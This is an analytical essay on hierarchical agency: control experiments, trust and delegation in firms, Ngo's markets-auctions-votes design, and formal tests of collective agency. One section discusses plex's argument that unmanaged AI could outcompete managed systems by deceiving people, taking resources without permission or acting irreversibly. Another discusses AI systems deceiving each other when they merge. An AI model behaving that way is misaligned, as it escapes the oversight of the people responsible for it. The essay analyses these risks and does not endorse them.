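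Later experiments suggest that control often does less harm than earlier ones found. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants in all. Control again reduced willing effort, but usually by too little to cancel its benefits. In 2011, Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that people reacted less badly to a minimum that did not single out one person. Control can therefore reduce willing effort, by an amount that depends on the people and on how they interpret the rule.

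Like the budget cap, a minimum hides information from the controller. If a subordinate gives exactly the minimum of 10, the controller cannot tell whether he is selfish or would have given 30 if she had trusted him. If she sets no minimum, she gets less from a selfish subordinate but learns more about whether to trust him next time.

The experiment does not support plex's explanation of why managed parts are weak. The minimum ruled out only small contributions, so subordinates lost no useful option and could still give as much as they liked. Their contributions therefore fell because of how they felt about the control.

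### Trust between headquarters and plants

*The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, studies trust in real organisations. In their model, the head of a firm can solve a plant's problems herself or leave them to the plant manager. The manager gets only some of them right, perhaps because a supplier bribes him to buy overpriced equipment, but each problem he handles leaves the head more time to run other plants.

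In a simplified version, each plant has 50 problems a week, and the head has time to solve 100. If each manager handles 30 problems and passes on 20, she can run five plants. If each handles 40 and passes on 10, she can run ten. Suppose every problem solved correctly earns 1 and a plant costs 40 a week to run. The table shows the firm's weekly profit if the head gets everything right.

| Share of problems that managers get right | Profit with five plants | Profit with ten plants |
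|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 35 | 60 |

The head should delegate the extra problems only if she expects managers to get more than 80 per cent of them right. Greater trust therefore leads to more delegation and a larger firm, even though the head would make fewer mistakes herself.

To test this, the researchers interviewed plant managers in almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturing firms in 12 countries. They asked how much a manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers. The researchers measured trust with surveys of how many people in the headquarters' region agreed that "most people can be trusted".

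Firms from high-trust regions delegated more. When the share of trusting people in a region was 12 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), delegation was about 0.15 of a standard deviation higher. This difference fell to 0.07 when the researchers accounted for country, industry, firm size, skills and other differences. With the same adjustments, the difference in trust between the least trusting region, Assam in India, and the most trusting, Norrland in Sweden, corresponded to 0.37 of a standard deviation more delegation.

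Comparing plants in the same place that belong to different multinational firms helps separate the effect of trust from that of other local conditions. In California, for example, a Swedish firm's plant would typically have more independence than a French firm's, since people in Sweden are more trusting. Researchers also found more delegation when people in the owner's country particularly trusted people from the plant's country. This held when they used religious similarity between countries to estimate the effect of trust, which makes it less likely that delegation caused the trust, although religion could affect how firms work in other ways.

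The model also implies that trust should matter more when supervision is difficult. When the chief executive worked at a different site, the 12-point difference in trust was associated with about 0.11 of a standard deviation more delegation. When the chief executive worked at the plant, the increase was about 0.03 and not statistically significant. This is consistent with controllers having less need to trust subordinates they can easily watch. But both estimates are uncertain enough that the gap between them could be due to chance.

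The study supports the claim that controllers delegate more when they expect good conduct, but it does not show that close control made plant managers less capable. Trust also accounts for only a small part of the variation in delegation, about 81 per cent of which was unrelated to either country or industry.

Neither study can show how the parts of one mind respond to management. A participant in the experiment understands that the controller distrusts him and can take offence, and a plant manager knows what people in his country normally expect of a boss. A drive such as hunger may be unable to do either. Control could reduce the drive's effort in the same way only if the drive could recognise distrust and respond to it, which a subordinate in Dayan and Hinton's maze cannot do.

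### Would unmanaged systems win?

plex draws a larger conclusion about AI. If management weakens a system, unmanaged AI systems will tend to outmanoeuvre managed ones. Competition will then favour systems with fewer and fewer restraints, and by default this will destroy what both humans and current AI systems value. plex thinks that only a solution to AI alignment based on sound theory can prevent this.

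How quickly unmanaged systems would catch up with managed ones depends on how much management slows growth. Suppose unmanaged systems increase their resources by 20 per cent a year, while managed systems start with ten times as much. If management reduces the managed systems' growth to 18 per cent, the unmanaged ones need about 137 years to catch up. If it reduces that growth to 10 per cent, the unmanaged ones need about 26 years. plex gives no estimate of the slowdown, and informal observations of people are a poor guide to it.

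The calculation also assumes that the managed systems do nothing to stop their rivals, but management can let agents cooperate on a scale that free agents cannot match. An animal's body manages its cells closely. It limits when they divide, and many destroy themselves when they are damaged or no longer needed. A cancer cell escapes some of these controls and outgrows its neighbours, but it usually dies with the body. Animals have nevertheless flourished for hundreds of millions of years, because their cells can do things together that no free-living cell can do. Firms also give employees less freedom than independent traders have, and still dominate many markets.

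People also decide which AI systems get computers, money and access to other systems. A company may prefer a slower assistant that accepts correction to a faster one that might empty the company's bank account. To overcome this disadvantage, an unmanaged system would have to deceive people or acquire resources without their permission.

The danger remains. The body's controls evolved over a very long time and still sometimes fail, while AI developers have had only a few years to build theirs. Two competing developers might each loosen their restraints because the other could gain a lead by doing so, even if both would prefer to keep them. An unmanaged system could also do something irreversible without first outgrowing its rivals.

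## When the parts bargain, and whether the whole is one agent

In the models so far, the controller has authority from the start. Authority can also come from an agreement among the parts. When two flatmates pool their money for food, for instance, neither is in charge of the shared budget until they agree what it is for.

The best-known result about such agreements comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved it in 1955. Suppose that every part maximises expected utility, that the whole does too, and that they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the whole is indifferent between two options whenever every part is. Then the whole's utility must be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, give or take a constant:

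U = *w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂ + … + *w*ₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't say what the weights are, so the parts still have to bargain over them.

Richard Ngo thinks that a weighted sum is too rigid a basis for an agreement. In his example, Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get themselves, and a tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. If there are ten cakes and Alice gets *a* of them, the whole's utility is

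*wa* + (1 − *w*)(10 − *a*)

With *w* = 0.51, every cake moved from Bob to Alice adds 0.02 to the total, so Alice gets all ten. With *w* = 0.49, Bob gets them all. At exactly 0.5, the total is 5 however they divide the cakes, so the smallest bribe could send all ten to either of them.

This happens because the utilities are linear. If *n* cakes were worth √*n* to each of them, equal weights would give them five cakes each. One reader added that if Alice's utility is truly linear, she shouldn't mind all-or-nothing results if the odds are good. Suppose there is £10 to spend, and a cake costs £1 for one of them and £2 for the other, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If they split the money, each gets 3.75 cakes on average. If they spend it all on whoever gets the lower price, each gets ten cakes half the time, or five on average.

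Ngo agreed, but replied that such a deal fails under less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob can each gain by misstating the costs. Once Bob learns that he will get no more cake, he has good reason to leave. An ally of Alice could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would shift Bob's money towards her.

Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the ten cakes because that seems fair. But a whole that maximises expected utility can never prefer the toss to both of its results, since the toss is worth the average of the two. To prefer it, the whole must give up the *independence axiom*, an assumption behind expected utility which says that mixing the same third option into two choices doesn't change which is better. Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom for this reason, as he thinks agents should be able to keep to a fair arrangement they agreed on earlier.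 One can also keep the axiom and count "Bob lost a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Bob got nothing", but then Alice and Bob must care about something besides how much cake they get.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Adding up the parts' utilities requires knowing them, and often the only way to find out is to ask. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing between a film, worth 3 to Alice and nothing to Bob, and a play, worth 4 to Bob and nothing to Alice. If both are honest, they see the play. If Alice claims the film is worth 10 to her, they see the film, unless Bob claims 20 for the play. Capping claims at 10 doesn't help, because both will claim 10 and the totals will no longer show who cares more.

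Ngo therefore expects parts that cannot check each other's honesty to agree on an incentive-compatible rule. His best-known example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts a cake into two pieces she values equally, she gets half the value by her own measure, whichever piece Bob takes.

That rule is less incentive-compatible than it looks. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob eats only chocolate. She can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and the rest of the cake in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice keeps nearly three-quarters of the cake.

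Payments can also make an ordinary sum incentive-compatible. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule, the whole still picks the option with the highest total, but any part whose report changes the result pays what the others lose by it. Bob gets his play and pays 3, because Alice would otherwise have had her film. If Alice claims 5 to get the film, she must pay 4 for something worth 3 to her. Ngo's complaint about misreporting therefore applies to sums without payments. But under the VCG rule, two parts that want the same thing can exaggerate together so that neither has to pay. The parts also need a currency that they all value equally. People can use money, but it is unclear what the parts of a mind would use.

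### Markets, auctions and votes

Parts cannot foresee every decision they will face, so Ngo suggests that they bargain over methods of deciding rather than outcomes. For example, they could give each part one kind of decision, or let one part choose which other part to delegate to. In 2025 he outlined a more elaborate design, *coalitional agency*, with separate rules for beliefs, plans and values. It starts from active inference but replaces the averaging used there.

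Ngo proposes a prediction market for beliefs. Suppose a contract pays £1 if it rains and costs 50p. A part that thinks rain is 80 per cent likely expects to gain 30p on each contract it buys. If it exaggerates its confidence and pays 90p, it expects to lose 10p. The parts also have a reason to correct inconsistent prices. If "rain" costs 50p and "no rain" costs 40p, anyone who buys both is certain to make 10p. But a trader that can influence the result can still profit from that influence, like the forecaster that ruined the bank.

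Plans need a different rule. A part can profit by forecasting one detail of a plan correctly, but it needs control of every step to carry the plan out. Ngo therefore proposes that the parts bid for the right to act, and that the winner receive the reward from its plan. A part that expects a reward of 6 will not bid 10, because it would expect to lose 4. One reader objected that a part might overbid to mislead the others and profit later. It would lose something on each deception, but its later gains might exceed those losses over a long series of auctions.

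Values are harder, because no later event shows that a value was right, so a market can't settle bets on them. Ngo turns to voting and borrows a rule that the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for an imaginary parliament of moral theories. In a *random ballot*, one vote is drawn at random and the whole adopts that option, so each option's probability of being adopted equals its share of the votes. A part's vote matters only if it is drawn, so without deals between the parts, each part does best to vote for its real favourite.

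Ngo hopes that the parts will make deals. Suppose two parts have equal votes. Each one's favourite is worth 10 to itself and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 7 to both. If both vote for their favourites, each favourite wins half the time, so each part gets 5 on average. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 7. But a part that promises to vote for the compromise and then votes for its favourite gets 10 half the time and 7 otherwise, or 8.5 on average. The compromise therefore depends on both parts keeping their agreement, and there may be no outside party to enforce it. Ngo also concedes that parts would start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

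Researchers have proved results about several pieces of this design. Garrabrant and others showed that a market of computer programs can reach prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit without limit. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a theory of agents whose parts bid to make decisions. Andrew Critch studied parts with different beliefs, and proved that an efficient agreement shifts weight towards the parts that predict well. For example, if two parts start with equal weights and give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights will be four to one after it rains.

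Ngo conjectures that parts bargaining over how to make decisions would, in many cases, arrive at something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. One could then say that the market prices are the beliefs of the whole and the results of the votes are its goals. Nobody has proved that these mechanisms work together, and Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative.

### Why the parts might merge completely

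One reader argued that two AI systems planning to merge would insist on an efficient deal, meaning one that can't be improved for either without making the other worse off. Every such deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, provided that the two can toss coins. Suppose again that *n* cakes are worth √*n*, and that Alice gets nine cakes and Bob one. Their utilities are 3 and 1. With weights of 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 10, compared with 8.9 for an equal split, and no other division does better. Any other efficient division is the best one for some other pair of weights. So the merged system seems to be Harsanyi's kind of agent after all.

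Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each partner is responsible for some decisions and they cannot always talk first, their choices will sometimes clash, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by making one partner a dictator who promises to serve both, but once she has the power, she may have little reason to keep the promise. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason. The reader and Ngo can both be right, because parts may want a deal that they cannot trust each other to keep.

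Another reader suggested that two AI systems could establish trust by building a successor together, each watching the other, and then handing over all their resources to it. Ngo replied that this works if their goals are written out explicitly, but not if the goals are buried in neural networks that neither can interpret. A system might also rewrite itself before the deal so that it really would be furious without cake, and then demand a larger share. The reader thought very capable systems could work out each other's original goals from their histories. Ngo doubted it, because a system that is better at detecting deception will face others that are better at deceiving.

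Another objection is that coalitions are unnecessary, since a single agent could choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse. Ngo compared this to dropping companies from economics because individuals could sign separate contracts. But a company's personnel policy governs all its employees at once, and they may fight over what it should be, which is hard to see by looking at each contract separately. His answer shows that coalitions are a useful level of description, but not that an agent has to be built as one.

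Another critic expected coalitions to collapse into rule by one part, perhaps because the parts would pick a leader at random. He also thought close cooperation turns parts into components of a single whole. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs, but it behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. Ngo replied that picking a leader at random is very inefficient, as it is for the two voters who get 5 each instead of 7. He granted that countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, but said other countries tend to overtake them. Another reader expected dictatorships to become competitive again once AI can do most human work.

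Ngo keeps the parts separate mainly because they may think in different concepts. One part may find a clever plan that another expects to fail, based on its own rules of thumb, even though it can't identify a specific flaw. A perfect planner could ignore that warning, as a chess program ignores rules of thumb once it has calculated far enough ahead. Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal utility maximisers converge at the limit of perfect planning, but he thinks real agents, including ones much more capable than people, will be well short of it.

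### What a theory of hierarchical agency would need

Ngo admits that a decision procedure does not automatically have beliefs or goals, even if all the parts that use it do. This matters to Jan Kulveit, who has three requirements for the theory he is looking for:

- **The same kind of object at every level.** If agents vote and the result is a contract, the theory fails, because a contract is not an agent.
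- **Enough expressive power for real situations.** The theory should cover conflicts between levels, and cases where the whole gains agency at its parts' expense.
- **Real goals and beliefs.** Different levels should be able to believe different things and have goals about one another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

Kulveit thinks that Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, a mathematical account of agents and their environments, come close but suit actions better than beliefs or goals. Claude, his partner in the dialogue, judged that game theory and mechanism design usually use different kinds of objects at different levels, such as players and coalitions, and that standard models of sequential decisions deal more with actions than with beliefs and goals. These were quick judgments made in conversation, and nobody worked through the mathematics.

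Kulveit likes active inference because it is an attempt to express everything as beliefs. He hopes for a theory that could eventually be used to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, or for its values to change in a way we would consider fair.

### Two coins and no shared purpose

A reviewer of Kulveit's post proposed a simple model of when a group has a purpose of its own. An agent makes a decision *d* while the world is in some state *w*, and *d* and *w* together determine the probabilities of the outcomes. The decision shows *intent* if it is better than every alternative under some set of beliefs and some utility function. The beliefs may include that *w* depends on *d*.

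Suppose first that one agent can pick heads, pick tails or flip a fair coin, and nothing else affects the outcome. If heads is worth *h* to it and tails *t*, flipping is worth (*h* + *t*)/2. This average can't exceed both *h* and *t*, so no utility function makes flipping the single best choice.

Suppose two players each have these three choices, and both flip. Each can treat the other as part of the world. The first player may want the two results to match and believe the other will pick the opposite of any side she picks. Picking a side then gives her no chance of a match, while flipping gives her a 50% chance. The second player may want the results to differ and believe the first will copy any side he picks. Flipping is again the best choice, so both players show intent.

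When both players flip coins, the pair does not show intent. Nothing lies outside the pair for it to have beliefs about, and the two flips make each of the four results equally likely. The flips are therefore worth the average value of the four results to the pair, and picking the best result is at least as good. If both players had picked heads, the pair would have shown intent, since it could have wanted two heads.

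The model makes precise the idea that parts can have purposes while their whole has none. But its test is too easy to pass, because two strangers who both pick heads for unrelated reasons pass as a pair, although nothing connects them. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and thought a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

### Testing whether a group acts as one

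*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses a stricter test. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond start with a detailed model of the parts and ask whether a simpler model, with one rational decision-maker in place of several, makes the same predictions. The two models must still agree after somebody intervenes, for instance by changing what the parts want. They also require an agent's behaviour to change with its circumstances, because otherwise a lectern would count as an agent that values every outcome equally. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members follow fixed policies whatever happens cannot be an agent in this sense.

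One of their examples combines a behavioural goal with a predictive one. In an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic forecasts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest forecast. The critic's goal is to forecast accurately and the actor's is to get a high forecast, so neither aims at reward itself. Suppose action A brings a reward of 5 and action B brings 8. The critic learns this and the actor picks B. If the reward for A then rises to 10, the critic raises its forecast for A and the actor switches to A.

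Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a one-step version of this system is equivalent to a single agent that maximises reward. The proof assumes that the critic is scored against the true reward, which is not the case for the cleaning robot that switches off the light.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. They compared the errors in these predictions with those of a forecast that nothing would change.

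| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median of citizens' choices | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen picked at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The VCG result is unsurprising, because that rule picks whatever maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and the simulation gave countries a utility function of the same form. The median result is more informative, since the median does not maximise that sum. When a random citizen decides, using the single-agent model makes predictions worse than having no model, although some of the error comes from the random draw, which no model could predict.

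Under Ngo's random ballot, too, one randomly chosen voter decides unless the voters reach a compromise first. The simulation therefore gives some reason to doubt that a whole governed by random ballots would look like one agent. But it did not include bargaining between voters, so it does not test his full proposal.

*Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about 1,000 people settle on the simplest shared aim, keeping the group going, because their members cannot communicate enough to agree on complex values. A small family firm can keep richer aims. But groups that fail to preserve themselves disappear, so the survivors would look as if they aimed mainly at survival even if few groups had that as their main goal.

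#### When every part gains

A group may behave as one agent without being good for its members. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when joining a whole benefits every part. They describe each agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, where a higher probability means the agent both expects the outcome more and likes it more. An outcome's value to an agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. A whole is then the same kind of object as its parts, which meets Kulveit's first requirement.

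Suppose two parts are choosing dinner. Both give pasta a probability of 0.9. The first gives curry 0.09 and pizza 0.01, and the second gives curry 0.01 and pizza 0.09. With equal weights, *linear pooling* averages the two probabilities for each dish, while *logarithmic pooling* takes the square root of their product and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | Pasta | Curry | Pizza | Average value to each part |
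|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| Linear pool | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | −0.318 |

Both parts gain under logarithmic pooling, because they get pasta more often, and both lose under linear pooling, because each sometimes gets the dish it likes least. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to letting a randomly chosen part decide, and prove that it can never make some parts better off without making others worse off. Logarithmic pooling can, but only when there are three or more outcomes, and even then some sets of parts are incompatible whatever weights they use.

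These results assume, oddly, that a part on its own picks its dinner at random according to its probabilities, so it eats curry 9 per cent of the time even though it values pasta more. If it could choose, it would eat pasta every night, for a value of −0.105, which no pool in the example matches. The theorems therefore show when a part does better by joining a pool than by picking at random, which is an easier test than doing better than it would by choosing freely.

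One can also mathematically split any such agent into as many different parts as one likes, so a successful split is no evidence that a neural network really contains those parts. Lee and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

They also prove that a part can gain from joining a whole while one of its own parts loses. For example, a company might gain from a merger while its research department loses because the merged firm wants less research. So an agreement that every member accepts can still give some of the members' own parts a reason to resist it.
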